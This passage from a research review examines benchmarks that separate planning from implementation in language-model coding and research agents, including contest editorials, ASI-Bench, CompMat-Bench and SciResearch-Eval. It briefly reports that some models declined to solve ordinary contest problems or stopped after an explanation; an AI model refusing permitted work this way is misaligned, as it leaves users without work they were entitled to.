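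Newer models show the same pattern, although the evidence comes from plans by other models rather than by experts. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 175 contest-style problems from LiveCodeBench with their optional reasoning modes turned off. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 65.7% directly and 66.9% from its own plans. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 53.7% directly, 50.7% from its own plans and 72.2% from GPT-5.6 Sol's plans, which was more than GPT-5.6 Sol itself solved. On a second benchmark, which asks for single functions and specifies them in detail, GPT-5.6 Sol's plans raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by less than four points. A plan adds less when the task statement already specifies most of the behaviour.

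### Problems that stayed unsolved

The models failed on an average of 62% of problems even with a correct algorithm in the prompt. On the hardest third of problems, the expert's editorial doubled the solve rate, but five out of six attempts still failed. GPT-5 left 14 problems unsolved, 11 of them in the hardest third.

Whether planning or implementation is the larger weakness depends on the model. Estimating *p* and *q* from each model's scores gives 0.35 and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4, which is limited more by planning, and 0.81 and 0.64 for o3, which is limited more by implementation.

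Hadhoud and colleagues go too far in attributing every failure with an expert editorial to implementation. An editorial can leave out steps that its intended readers would know, and working these out is operationalization. Some failures also involved no real attempt at a program. Across all three conditions, 91 of the 4,731 replies were counted as compilation errors although they contained no compilable C++. In some, the model declined to solve the problem, and in others it stopped after an explanation or wrote in Python. Most of these replies came from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so o3's *q* partly reflects unfinished answers.

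Allowing only one attempt also makes the models' coding look worse than it would in ordinary use. In a small follow-up, Hadhoud and colleagues let four open models make a few revisions, starting from the models' own editorials. Scores rose more when the models revised their code after seeing only the verdict, such as "wrong answer" or "too slow", than when they revised the editorial.

Another way to separate the two steps is to have an expert read the plans. A medallist from the International Olympiad in Informatics checked the editorials that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the 11 problems of one contest, without knowing which model had written which. Of these 22 editorials, 15 described a correct algorithm, and 12 of those 15 led to a program that passed. None of the seven incorrect ones did. The two models planned correctly 68% of the time and successfully coded 80% of their correct plans.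 These rates come from direct counts, not from dividing one score by another. But the sample is small, and the problems with correct plans were probably also easier to code.

### Correct editorials that are hard to follow

The same annotator found some model-written editorials easier to follow than the expert's, although they described the same correct algorithm. In the clearest example, a program receives proposed prerequisites for university courses one at a time and must accept each one only if students can still finish every course within *K* semesters. Both the expert's and DeepSeek-R1's solutions store, for each course, the length of the longest chain of prerequisites leading to it and the length of the longest chain starting from it. A new prerequisite joins two chains, and the program rejects it if the combined chain is too long.

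The expert's editorial presents this test as a lemma and leaves the proof as an exercise. It gives pseudocode for updating one of the two numbers and notes that the other update works the same way. R1's editorial explains why a chain of courses needs as many semesters as it has courses, then describes both updates in full. The models' editorials were consistently longer than the experts'. Experts write for contestants who already know the standard techniques.

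Hadhoud and colleagues give a second example, in which GPT-5's editorial was easier to follow. The two methods in this example differ more than the label "same as golden" implies. The expert merges blocks of occupied positions in a tree, while GPT-5 keeps a sorted set for each starting position and scans the positions once. GPT-5's editorial may be clearer because its method is simpler.

The gain from giving a model an editorial depends on how the editorial is written as well as on the algorithm it describes. Suppose two editorials describe the same algorithm, so that neither leaves the model to choose one, but the model can write working code only from the more detailed editorial. It would then improve only when given that one. An experimenter who used the terse one would underestimate the value of the plan and blame the remaining failures on weak coding.

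The annotator's judgment shows only what one expert found easier to read, but some of the scores are consistent with it. Hadhoud and colleagues had models write code from editorials written by other, strong models, and in a few combinations the coding model solved more problems than it did with the expert's editorials. More accurate algorithms can't explain that result, because the expert's were right on every problem and the models' were sometimes wrong.

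DeepSeek-R1 solved 16 of the 26 easiest problems directly, 17 with the expert's editorial and 23 with its own. Of the 28 problems of middle difficulty, it solved 15 with the expert's editorial and 11 with its own. A fuller explanation may have helped R1 more where it could already find the algorithm, and the expert's idea may have helped more where it couldn't. Alternatively, R1 may have benefited from the extra reasoning it did while writing its editorials. No other model solved more problems overall with its own editorials, so the pattern could also be specific to R1 or due to chance.

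"Wording" here probably means how much the writer spells out, not which words they choose. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, tested this with short blocks of comments that described a solution. They placed comments written by stronger models at the start of programs for four small models to complete. On problems that the stronger model had solved, the comments raised the small models' solve rates by an average of 17.2 points. Pan and colleagues then rewrote the correct comments in four ways. Replacing specific details with generalities hurt performance, but paraphrasing the comments, cutting them to about half their length and adding phrases such as "I think" did not.

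The comments also had to be correct to help. When Pan and colleagues changed one central step but kept the style the same, the gain disappeared. The small model Qwen3-8B solved 53.6% of these problems without comments, 70.8% with correct ones and 48.2% with the altered ones. When they shuffled the lines of correct comments instead, about two-thirds of the average gain remained. The small models seem to have used the comments more as a collection of separate facts about the solution than as a sequence of steps.

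This evidence suggests that when a write-up leaves a proof as an exercise, its brevity matters less than whether it omits details the coder needs. Presentation may matter more in longer tasks. In the NanoGPT experiment, scores changed a great deal with the format of the hint even when the information stayed nearly the same.

### Contest problems and research tasks

The effect of a plan's level of detail should carry over to research agents, and testing an agent's own written plan alongside the expert's should be useful there too. The numbers from competitive programming don't carry over, because contest problems differ from research tasks in ways that affect both planning and implementation.

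Every contest problem has a known solution, and the statement contains clues to it. An experienced contestant can infer from the limits on input size roughly how fast the algorithm has to be. In its editorial for the second example above, GPT-5 noted that certain values never exceed 500 and called this "the key". A researcher can't be sure that a solution exists, or that the difficulty lies where it seems to. Benchmarks built from published papers also have known solutions, but their task descriptions rarely reveal as much about the form of the solution.

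Contest tests accept any correct program, whichever algorithm it uses, while RExBench can fail an agent for a reasonable choice that differs from the reference solution. Scoring is pass or fail, so a program that fails on a single input gets no credit. Because a test takes seconds, Hadhoud and colleagues could judge thousands of programs, whereas InnovatorBench's hint experiment had only one score per task in each condition.

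The largest difference between contests and AI research is that contests involve no long experiments. A contestant can prove that an algorithm is correct before writing any code, and few important choices remain after that. A research method usually leaves settings that the agent can find only by experiment, such as how fast a model should learn or how much data it needs. The agent must also schedule long jobs, interpret noisy results and decide when to stop.

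Problem setters also try to make the idea difficult and the program short, so supplying the idea should help more in a contest than in a research project where most of the work is building and running the experiment. Coding well from editorials shows that a model can turn a complete algorithm into a short program, which is only a small part of a research agent's implementation work.

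## Withdrawing guidance step by step: ASI-Bench

A contest editorial supplies an algorithm together with most of its steps, so a gain from it doesn't show which of the two the model lacked. ASI-Bench, published in August 2026, supplies them separately. It contains 60 research projects. Each has four prompts with the same objective, data, required outputs and scoring, but different amounts of guidance:

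- B1 gives the full procedure, including the equations and settings.
- B2 gives the method and leaves the agent to work out the procedure.
- B3 gives only the goal, the data and the required outputs.
- B4 is B3 with irrelevant information added.

In B3, agents get no guidance. The difference between B2 and B3 should reflect how well agents choose a method. The difference between B1 and B2 should reflect operationalization, the step between choosing a method and coding it. The 2024 designs, which compared agents with and without guidance, could not isolate this step.

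The 60 projects come from 11 fields, including mathematics, astronomy, medicine and robotics. Zhou and colleagues say they take more than 35 hours of agent time in total, or about 35 minutes each. This is far longer than a contest problem takes but much shorter than InnovatorBench's limits of 24 or 48 hours. Experts wrote the tasks and reviewed them in five rounds, checking for prompts that gave away too much and for faulty scoring. Each task's score combines validity checks with weighted partial credit, so an average of 50 doesn't mean an agent completed half the projects.

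### One task at four levels

In the example task that Zhou and colleagues print in full, the agent works from recorded snapshots of a two-dimensional field, *u*, on a periodic surface (one whose opposite edges join up). The agent has to build a model that reproduces the observed patterns, predict the field from a new starting state, and report a spatial spectrum and several physical measurements.

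The B1 prompt identifies the system as a variant of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and gives its terms in the form a solver needs. Written with ordinary derivatives, the equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* = −α*u* − ∂²*u*/∂*x*² − μ ∂²*u*/∂*y*² − ν ∂⁴*u*/∂*x*⁴ − 2γ ∂⁴*u*/∂*x*²∂*y*² − δ ∂⁴*u*/∂*y*⁴ + ∇²*f*,

where

*f* = (λ₁/2)(∂*u*/∂*x*)² + λ₂(∂*u*/∂*x*)(∂*u*/∂*y*) + (λ₃/2)(∂*u*/∂*y*)².

The second-derivative terms make long waves grow, the fourth-derivative terms damp short waves, and *f* transfers energy between the two. The prompt also gives the value of every coefficient, then instructions for solving the equation.

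The agent first breaks the field into waves with a Fourier transform, which turns each derivative into a multiplication. For a wave with wavenumber *k* in the *x* direction and *m* in the *y* direction, the linear part of the equation reduces to multiplying by

*L* = −α + *k*² + μ*m*² − ν*k*⁴ − 2γ*k*²*m*² − δ*m*⁴.

Next, the agent computes *f* on the grid, transforms it and multiplies it by −(*k*² + *m*²). It must also set the highest third of the wavenumbers to zero, because multiplying two waves produces a wave that may be too short for the grid to represent. On a grid of 128 points, for example, two waves with wavenumber 50 produce one with wavenumber 100, which looks the same on the grid as wavenumber 28 and corrupts the result. If the agent discards everything above 42, the highest product is 84, which appears as 44 and is discarded too.

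The last part of the procedure advances the field in time. Doubling a wave's wavenumber makes its fourth-order damping 16 times as strong, so the system is stiff, meaning that a simple solver would need extremely small time steps to stay stable. B1 specifies the ETDRK4 method, which handles the linear part exactly by multiplying each wave by *e*^(*L*Δ*t*) and evaluates the nonlinear part four times per step. The prompt gives each stage in full and names a technique for computing the coefficients without large rounding errors.

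The other prompts remove most of this:

| Information | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | Every term | The kinds of terms, in words | None | Names of several unrelated families of equations |
| Coefficients | Values and the terms they belong to | Values in a file, under neutral names | A file of system parameters | The same file |
| Treatment of space | Fourier method with formulas | Spectral methods recommended | None | Fourier methods in a list of options |
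| Treatment of time | ETDRK4 with formulas | Three suitable kinds of solver | None | Exponential methods in a list of options |
| Aliasing | Discard the highest third | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

In this example, B2 describes the physics and advises the agent to inspect the data before choosing a solver. It doesn't specify one method, but calls ETD-style solvers, the family that includes ETDRK4, "often competitive" and adds that other choices are reasonable. Zhou and colleagues sometimes describe B2 differently, as giving only the name of the method.

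B4 adds misleading suggestions, such as a question about whether the system might be a Cahn–Hilliard equation (a model of how mixtures separate), along with chatter about sports and semiconductor markets. But its list of possible techniques also includes Fourier solvers and exponential integrators, the two that B1 combines, so the extra material contains part of a hint. If agents score the same on B4 as on B3, they may have ignored the distractions, or the hint may have offset the harm the distractions caused.

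### Scores and costs at each level

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 agent configurations, each a language model in a particular scaffold, without access to external tools. The table shows some of them. Scores are averages over 60 tasks and three runs, with the standard deviation between runs. Claude Opus 5 had only one run, so it has no standard deviation.

| Model and scaffold | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
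|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra), Codex | 71.78 ± 0.46 | 49.57 ± 2.31 | 51.60 ± 3.65 | 50.41 ± 3.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh), Codex | 62.75 ± 3.05 | 42.96 ± 1.59 | 40.86 ± 2.35 | 40.74 ± 1.77 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 72.29 | 45.80 | 40.70 | 42.39 |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 63.05 ± 1.40 | 35.45 ± 3.76 | 33.09 ± 1.36 | 35.01 ± 3.40 |
| Kimi K3, Claude Code | 55.79 ± 4.86 | 35.24 ± 3.36 | 27.78 ± 2.02 | 29.57 ± 0.46 |
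| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 52.48 ± 6.27 | 36.25 ± 4.57 | 31.73 ± 3.44 | 29.59 ± 1.51 |
| Kimi K2.7, Claude Code | 44.43 ± 1.90 | 23.84 ± 0.40 | 19.75 ± 0.74 | 21.34 ± 2.26 |
| Kimi K2.7, Kimi Code | 29.99 ± 3.30 | 17.01 ± 0.10 | 15.65 ± 1.34 | 16.22 ± 0.85 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro, MiMo Code | 27.73 ± 4.33 | 11.33 ± 1.40 | 11.50 ± 1.36 | 14.11 ± 3.19 |
| Average of all 18 | 50.91 | 29.10 | 26.62 | 26.99 |

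Compared with B3, the full procedure raised the average score by 24.3 points and the method alone by 2.5. Scores fell from B1 to B2 in every configuration, by 13.0 to 27.6 points, so neither chance nor a few unusual models can explain the drop.

The effect of the method alone is less certain. Fifteen configurations scored higher in B2 than in B3, which suggests a real but small benefit. GPT-5.6 Sol at ultra, the highest reasoning level tested, scored two points higher without the method, but its scores varied too much between runs for that difference to be meaningful. The benefit reached 7.5 points for Kimi K3 in Claude Code and 5.1 for Claude Opus 5, so the method seems to have mattered more for some configurations than the low average implies.

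The scaffold affected both the score and the gain from a detailed procedure. With Claude Code, Kimi K2.7 scored 20.6 points higher in B1 than in B2, but with Kimi Code, the weaker scaffold, it scored only 13.0 points higher. RExBench's hints similarly helped less in aider.

Agents also used the most tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) in B2, averaging 6.91 million per task, compared with 4.35 million in B1 and about 5.4 million in B3. They took 49.7 minutes per task in B2 and 37.8 in B1. Agents given the method in B2 used about 27% more tokens than agents in B3 and scored 2.5 points higher.

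Zhou and colleagues suggest that an agent given a method without details must follow it and reconstruct everything else, whereas an agent in B3 can choose something easier. This resembles InnovatorBench's data tasks, where the agent did worse when it tried to copy a difficult reference solution. But agents in B2 may also have spent more because they had a better idea of what a good result required and kept working towards it. Comparing which methods the agents tried in B2 and B3, and when they stopped, would help distinguish these explanations.

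Spending more didn't reliably improve scores. In B3, GPT-5.6 Sol at its xhigh setting scored almost the same as Claude Opus 5 at about a quarter of the cost ($684 versus $2,728 per run). The ultra setting cost about $1,550.

### Choosing a procedure or working out its details

Zhou and colleagues interpret these results in two ways. They first argue that the central challenge for an agent is determining what procedure to pursue, not only carrying one out. They then argue that the main bottleneck is operationalization, not method selection. These claims are compatible if "what procedure to pursue" includes the details of the procedure, but they explain the first claim in terms of formulating research strategies, which is much closer to setting a direction.

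Their evidence for the first claim is that only one configuration scored above 50 in B3, and that it needed much more reasoning to do so. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol from xhigh to ultra raised its B3 score by 10.7 points. But the same change raised its B1 score by 9.0 points, even though B1 leaves the agent almost nothing to choose. Longer reasoning seems to have helped with the work in general rather than with choosing a procedure.

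The second claim rests on comparing two drops in score, 21.8 points when agents lose the procedure and a further 2.5 when they also lose the method. This is good evidence that agents benefit much more from B1's details than from B2's description of the method, but weaker evidence that operationalization is the main bottleneck, because it leaves out the points agents lose even with the full procedure in the prompt. Those losses averaged 49 points out of 100 across configurations, more than both drops combined. Some of that loss may come from unclear prompts or faulty scoring, as in SciCode, although Zhou and colleagues tested each reference solution before including its task. The rest suggests that agents also have trouble with implementation.

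### What the missing equation does to the comparison

The example task also suggests that the drop from B1 to B2 may not measure operationalization alone. B1 contains both the equation that governs the system and the steps for solving it. B2 removes both, so an agent can fail in B2 because it doesn't know how to build the solver or because it is solving the wrong equation.

B2's description fits several equations. It mentions weak damping, growth from second-order terms, damping from fourth-order terms, and a nonlinear part with a "conservation-type structure". A Cahn–Hilliard equation with added damping has all of these, but its nonlinear part depends on the cube of *u*, while the correct equation's depends on the squares of the slopes of *u*. The snapshots could rule out Cahn–Hilliard, because its patterns tend to settle down and the ones in the snapshots stay irregular, but the agent would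 have to think to make that comparison.

Even an agent that guessed the right form would have to work out which coefficient belongs to which term, because B2's data file gives the coefficients neutral names. If the file lists the same eight coefficients as B1, there are 40,320 ways to assign them. Fitting the model to the snapshots would eliminate nearly all of these, but that is a research problem that has little to do with turning a spectral method into a procedure.

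Finding the equation may be the harder part for a strong model. ETDRK4 and the rule for discarding high wavenumbers are standard techniques, and a model trained on the scientific literature has probably seen code for both, but it can't recall the equation behind unfamiliar snapshots in the same way. If an agent failed in B2 because it couldn't find the equation, the benchmark would count the failure as a loss of procedure, even though choosing a scientific model is closer to method selection than to operationalization.

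The problem probably affects other tasks too, because Zhou and colleagues' instructions for new tasks require B1 to include the equations along with the method and the steps. B2 will remove more of the science in some tasks than in others. In another ASI-Bench task, the agent must sharpen a blurred image and is given the blur kernel, which describes how each point of light spread out. The data already contain the main scientific relationship, so without the procedure the agent should mostly have to choose the algorithm and its settings.

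Two more prompts would separate the losses due to modelling the system from those due to operationalization. One would give the equation and its coefficients but not how to solve it. The other would give the full procedure for solving a general equation of this class but not say which equation applies. If scores stayed high with the equation alone, the agents' weakness would be in modelling the system, and if they were low, operationalization would be the better explanation.

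### Why a method may add little to a score

The small drop from B2 to B3 shows that current agents benefit little from being told the method, but it doesn't establish that they choose methods well. Agents that can't turn a method into a working procedure will do badly with any method, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. A bad choice might hurt the same agents much more if they could handle the details.

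B3 also leaves some clues. The example prompt states that the surface is periodic, which is a standard reason to use a Fourier method. An agent that makes this connection recovers part of B2 on its own.

Researchers can check method selection directly by comparing the methods agents choose with those in the original papers. *NatureBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can match the best published results in Nature-family papers, did this for 900 runs by ten agents on 90 tasks. It attributes most failures to the choice of method and to work that did not go deep enough, which differs from Zhou and colleagues' diagnosis. In 41.4% of runs, agents turned the scientific problem into an ordinary prediction problem by training a model to map inputs to known answers. Runs that used the same broad family of methods as the paper matched its result 37.7% of the time, compared with 29.6% for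 runs that used another family.

That eight-point difference is modest and may not come from the choice of method. Agents are likely to use the same family of methods as the paper most often when the paper used familiar machine learning, and those tasks may be easier for them. Classifying failures is also weaker evidence than rerunning a task with the missing information supplied, as SciTaRC's expert plans showed. Even so, NatureBench gives a reason to think that method selection is still a problem.

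### When the scoring favours the supplied procedure

A full procedure can raise an agent's score without improving the research, because it gives the agent the settings that produced the reference result. Without the procedure, as in RExBench, an agent can lose points for a reasonable choice that differs from the reference.

*BixBench3* (2026), a set of computational biology tasks, avoids this by naming the method in every prompt. It scores the agent's output against the published one, so a valid alternative method could score badly if its output had a different scale or format. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes a related difficulty. Scientists' solutions contain choices that don't affect whether the answer is correct, and early versions of its prompts often passed those choices on to the agent.

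ASI-Bench's example task may be sensitive to such choices. Equations of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky type are often chaotic, so tiny differences grow over time. Two correct solvers with different step sizes could predict visibly different fields at a late enough target time, though their spectra and other summary measurements would remain similar. Zhou and colleagues' reviewers looked for mismatches between tasks and scoring, so they may have caught the worst cases, but the average scores don't show how many points agents lost for valid alternatives.

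Zhang, Felix and colleagues (2026) designed the two levels of guidance in *CompMat-Bench* around this problem. Its 94 tasks come from 15 recent studies in computational materials science. The reduced prompt leaves out only guidance that the scoring doesn't check. In one task, the agent has to calculate the energies of magnetic waves in a crystal, and only the full prompt names the mathematical expansion and the matrix method to use. An answer within 10% of the reference passes under either prompt, whatever method the agent used.

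Reduced guidance lowered the pass rates of weaker agents on these single tasks, but not of stronger ones. The stronger agents did worse only when Zhang and colleagues also lengthened the workflow, so that the agent completed three or four linked steps and ran every simulation itself. This fits the ASI-Bench results, where the projects are long and even the best configurations lost over 20 points without the procedure. An agent may be able to work out the details of one step but make a mistake somewhere when it has to do so for several in a row.

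This comparison calls for caution because the benchmark has only eight workflows, so one or two failures change a pass rate considerably. Also, in 42 of the 94 single tasks, the full prompt contained no guidance to remove, so the two prompts were identical. Those tasks dilute any effect on the average. Of the other 52 tasks, 18 lost only explanations or hints.

The results with full guidance offer some independent support for treating operationalization as a separate weakness. Zhang and colleagues divided their tasks into preparing inputs for a computationally demanding simulation, analysing its outputs, and running a less demanding calculation from start to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 76.7% of the input-preparation tasks, which consist largely of choosing the right settings, compared with 96.6% of the analysis tasks and 97.1% of the complete calculations. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 36.7%,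 79.3% and 80.0%, respectively. Both models did much worse at preparing inputs, although they also couldn't run the simulations to check whether their settings were sensible.

### Guidance from a simulated researcher

ASI-Bench agents receive all their guidance at the start. *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns 40 ASI-Bench tasks and 160 tasks from four other benchmarks into conversations. (This is not the group behind InnovatorBench.) The agent receives the B3 prompt, and a second copy of the same language model plays a researcher who can offer the methodological guidance from B2 as advice. The researcher never sees the reference results.

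The agent must inspect the data, propose an approach and wait for the researcher's approval before doing the work, so it doesn't have to recognize that it needs help. The researcher then reviews the reported results and either asks for a specific revision or ends the task. ASI-Bench's original scoring program grades the final files.

For example, in a recorded run of the image-sharpening task, the researcher's first message asked for an iterative reconstruction that kept every pixel value nonnegative and used regularization, which discourages implausible images. The agent therefore knew the broad type of method before it proposed anything. It found that the image and the blur kernel were both 128 × 128 arrays, then proposed accelerated projected gradient descent with a search over regularization strengths. The researcher approved the plan and asked the agent to document its stopping rule.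 The agent reported stopping after 1,335 iterations and delivered the five required files. The main decisions left to the agent were the algorithm and its settings, which B2 also leaves open.

This arrangement could help show whether agents use a method better when they can discuss it, but the published results aren't enough to tell, because Wu and colleagues average their scores over all five benchmarks and give no separate figure for ASI-Bench. When the researcher had no assigned personality, the average scores were 51.0 for Claude Fable 5.1, 49.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 44.9 for GPT-6 Astra. These numbers can't be compared with ASI-Bench's B3 average of 26.62, because some of the other benchmarks require only an experimental design or a clarified problem statement.

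A separate figure would not be enough to calculate a gain either, because no agent in the study worked without a researcher. Even if one had, the difference between its score and the score with the conversation would reflect more than the B2 guidance, because the simulated researcher can also draw on its general scientific knowledge, question a weak plan and send back incomplete work. In the MLE-Ideator experiment, an instruction to keep improving accounted for about half the gain from real advice, so a reviewer might raise scores without supplying any method.

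Wu and colleagues varied how the researcher communicated by giving it one of four detailed personalities, or none, while keeping the facts of the task the same. On tasks in the physical sciences and engineering, which include 23 of the 40 tasks from ASI-Bench, GPT-6 Astra averaged 76.9 (95% confidence interval 64 to 88) with a researcher who had an engineering background and preferred detailed, concrete explanations, and 66.7 (59 to 74) with one who had no assigned personality. The intervals overlap, and the engineer condition had only one run per task. If the difference is real, the value of the same guidance depends partly on how it is explained, as the contest editorials also suggested.

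## Telling an agent the strategy or letting it reason longer: SciResearch-Eval

Agents in ASI-Bench lost far more points when they had to work out a procedure than when they had to choose a method. An agent can also follow a procedure that runs, fits the data closely and gives the wrong answer. To study this, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026), in *SciResearch-Eval*, gave agents a simulator that sometimes left out real physics. They tested whether a hint would help agents work around the missing physics, then ran the same tasks without hints at higher reasoning settings.

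### Measuring a material with a faulty simulator

The sample is a plate of unknown material. A heater warms its front face, and its rear face loses heat to the air. The agent must estimate the plate's conductivity, its heat capacity and how fast it loses heat to the air. With each estimate, the agent gives a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. It also predicts the result of an experiment it can't run.

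The agent starts with data from one experiment and may design up to four more, choosing the heater's power, the duration and the positions of the thermometers. It has a simulator of heat flowing through a plain one-piece plate, and a tool that adjusts the three properties until the simulator matches the data. But the real sample may have a feature that the simulator leaves out:

- conductivity that changes with temperature
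- a glued joint inside the plate, which resists the flow of heat
- radiation from the hot front face
- heat loss through the sides

The prompt doesn't mention these possibilities. The "real" sample is a more detailed simulation, so Weston and colleagues know the true values exactly. Of the 93 tasks, 38 have missing physics and offer no correct simulator. The rest test other problems, such as uninformative data, or are controls in which nothing is wrong.

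A good fit can be misleading here. In one example with a glued joint, the simulator's best fit looks almost perfect on a graph, but it gives a conductivity that is 12% too low. The only clue is that the small differences between the fit and the temperature readings follow a pattern and reach about 25 times the thermometers' noise.

### Coverage and the interval score

Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the agent's ranges. An agent that judges its uncertainty correctly should have coverage of about 95%. But coverage doesn't distinguish a precise agent from a vague one, because very wide ranges also contain the truth.

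The interval score takes width into account. For a range from *l* to *u*, with all values on a base-10 logarithmic scale,

interval score = (*u* − *l*) + 40 × (distance by which the range misses the truth).

The second term is zero if the range contains the truth. Lower scores are better. Weston and colleagues give four examples for a true conductivity of 0.70:

| Reported range | Contains 0.70? | Interval score |
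|---|---|---|
| 0.68–0.72 | Yes | 0.025 |
| 0.35–1.40 | Yes | 0.60 |
| 0.80–1.75 | No | 2.66 |
| 1.15–1.25 | No | 8.66 |

A narrow range in the wrong place worsens the score far more than a vague one does. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) showed in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that this kind of score is proper, meaning that a forecaster expects to do best by reporting its honest range. The factor of 40 makes this true for 95% ranges. Raising the top of a range slightly always adds to the width penalty, but it reduces the penalty for a miss by 40 times as much if the truth lies above the range. Raising the top therefore helps only if the truth has more than a 1 in 40 chance, or 2.5%, of lying above it. The same applies at the bottom, so the best range leaves a 2.5% chance of a miss on each side.

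Gneiting and Raftery also ran a simulation in which three methods produced ranges that contained the outcome about 95% of the time. Their average interval scores were 9.55, 10.64 and 16.09 (with the sign reversed, as above, so lower is better). The method with the narrowest ranges on average came second because its ranges were narrowest when the outcome was hardest to predict.

### How agents went wrong without a hint

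At their default settings, all nine models had coverage of at least 88% on the control tasks, where the simulator's physics was right. On the 38 tasks with missing physics, coverage was 99% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 94% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 62% for Claude Opus 5.5, 56% for Sonnet 5.5 and 49% for Haiku 5.5. The other four models, which were older or had open weights, had coverage between 20% and 39%.

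One practice task, which asks for a plate's conductivity at room temperature, shows the difference between Opus and Astra. The correct value is 0.70, and conductivity rises with temperature. Opus only ran experiments that heated the plate strongly, so it measured the conductivity of a hot plate and reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Astra added experiments with gentle heating and reported 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72. Opus could have reached nearly the same answer from its own data. Its two fits gave different conductivities at different temperatures, and extending a straight line through them to zero heating gives 0.71.

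Across the tasks with missing physics, Astra ran an experiment at half the initial power or less in 70% of its runs, while Opus did so in 8%. Astra based its final answer on a single experiment in 96% of runs, and the simulator typically fitted that experiment to within 1.4 times the noise. Opus more often combined several experiments, and its typical misfit was 21 times the noise.

Recognizing the flaw didn't ensure that an agent's ranges contained the truth. Two language models judged whether each agent's written conclusions named the missing physics. Opus named it in 35% of runs, and in those runs its ranges contained the truth 77% of the time. Astra's ranges contained the truth 82% of the time even when it didn't name the missing physics.

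### Three hints and their effects

Weston and colleagues wrote three one-paragraph hints to separate what a model "does not think to" do from what it "cannot" do:

- The general-practice hint tells the agent to check whether the data can determine each property, to treat patterned misfits as a possible sign of missing physics, and to rule out numerical errors first.
- The calibration hint warns that the fitting tool's ranges assume a correct simulator. It tells the agent to estimate how far the simulator's error could bias each property and to widen its ranges accordingly.
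- The strategy hint describes what Astra did. It tells the agent to look for conditions in which the simulator is still accurate, confirm that it fits those data to within the noise, and use only those data. It suggests weaker heating, shorter times, or thermometers placed away from the fault.

The strategy hint supplies a method but leaves the agent to design the experiments. Weston and colleagues gave each hint separately to Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 at their default reasoning settings, with three runs per task. The table covers the tasks with missing physics. An improvement of 2.5 times means the interval score fell to 40% of its value without a hint.

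| Model | Hint | Coverage | Change in coverage (points) | Improvement in interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | None | 62% | | |
| | General practice | 67% | +5 | 1.4 times |
| | Calibration | 63% | 0 | None detected |
| | Strategy | 66% | +4 | 2.5 times |
| Sonnet 5.5 | None | 56% | | |
| | General practice | 55% | −2 | None detected |
| | Calibration | 56% | −1 | None detected |
| | Strategy | 57% | 0 | 1.6 times |
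| Haiku 5.5 | None | 49% | | |
| | General practice | 52% | +3 | None detected |
| | Calibration | 50% | +1 | None detected |
| | Strategy | 56% | +7 | 1.8 times |

(Weston and colleagues calculated the changes in coverage before rounding.)

The advice to widen ranges had no detectable effect on any of the three models. Weston and colleagues conclude that a reluctance to report wide ranges isn't the problem. However, the standard prompt already included some of this advice: a warning that narrow ranges that miss the truth are penalized heavily and, in three of the four task families, an instruction to allow for an inadequate simulator. The advice is also hard to follow. Without a hint, Opus's typical error was about 17%, but its ranges typically reached only 8% either side of its estimate. To widen them by the right amount, it would need a rough measure of the simulator's error, which it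 could use to correct the estimate itself.

The strategy hint improved all three models' interval scores. General advice of similar length had little or no effect, so the gain doesn't come just from adding instructions. But the hint barely changed coverage, because the ranges became narrower as the estimates became more accurate. Suppose an estimate is off by 0.08 on the logarithmic scale, and its range extends 0.04 either side. The range is 0.08 wide and misses the true value by 0.04, so it scores 0.08 + 40 × 0.04, or 1.68. If a hint halves both the error and the width, the score improves to 0.84, but the range still misses the true value.

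Even the improved scores remained far from Astra's. Dividing Opus's average score of 0.77 by 2.5 gives about 0.31, roughly eight times Astra's 0.037.

Weston and colleagues wrote the strategy hint after studying Astra's runs on the same tasks, so it might have suited those tasks unusually well. To check, they fixed a test and its success criterion in advance, then generated a new set that included 34 tasks with missing physics. The hint improved interval scores by a factor of 2.2 for Opus and 1.7 for both Sonnet and Haiku. Coverage rose by one point for Opus and four for Haiku, and didn't change for Sonnet. The agents also followed the advice. Opus ran a gentle experiment in 93% of runs with the hint and 6% without it, and its typical error fell from 13% to 6% with the hint.

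### Which flaws the strategy solved

The averages cover three flaws. The strategy hint almost eliminated one and had little effect on the other two. The table shows coverage without and with the hint, and Astra's coverage without a hint.

| Missing physics | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Astra, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductivity changes with temperature | 73% → 98% | 81% → 98% | 63% → 74% | 100% |
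| Radiation from the front | 70% → 63% | 52% → 43% | 40% → 67% | 93% |
| Glued joint | 77% → 80% | 70% → 72% | 63% → 67% | 99% |
| Heat loss through the sides | 35% → 32% | 28% → 22% | 34% → 24% | 85% |

When conductivity changes with temperature, an agent only needs to heat the plate gently, because a plate that stays near room temperature has nearly constant conductivity. Opus's typical error on these tasks fell from about 6% to under 1%. Some of this gain may depend on the scoring, which accepts only the room-temperature value. Weston and colleagues acknowledge that an average over the experiment's temperatures would also be defensible, although the wording of their newer tasks makes this less of a problem.

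With radiation, gentle heating reduces the error but doesn't remove it, and the agents didn't also shorten their experiments. Opus's typical error fell from about 11% to 4%, but its ranges narrowed even more, so they contained the true value less often.

Gentle heating doesn't reduce the percentage error from a glued joint or from heat loss through the sides, because both effects shrink in proportion to the heating. Astra dealt with joints by placing thermometers inside the plate and measuring conductivity on either side of the joint. It dealt with heat loss by running experiments short enough that little heat escaped through the sides.

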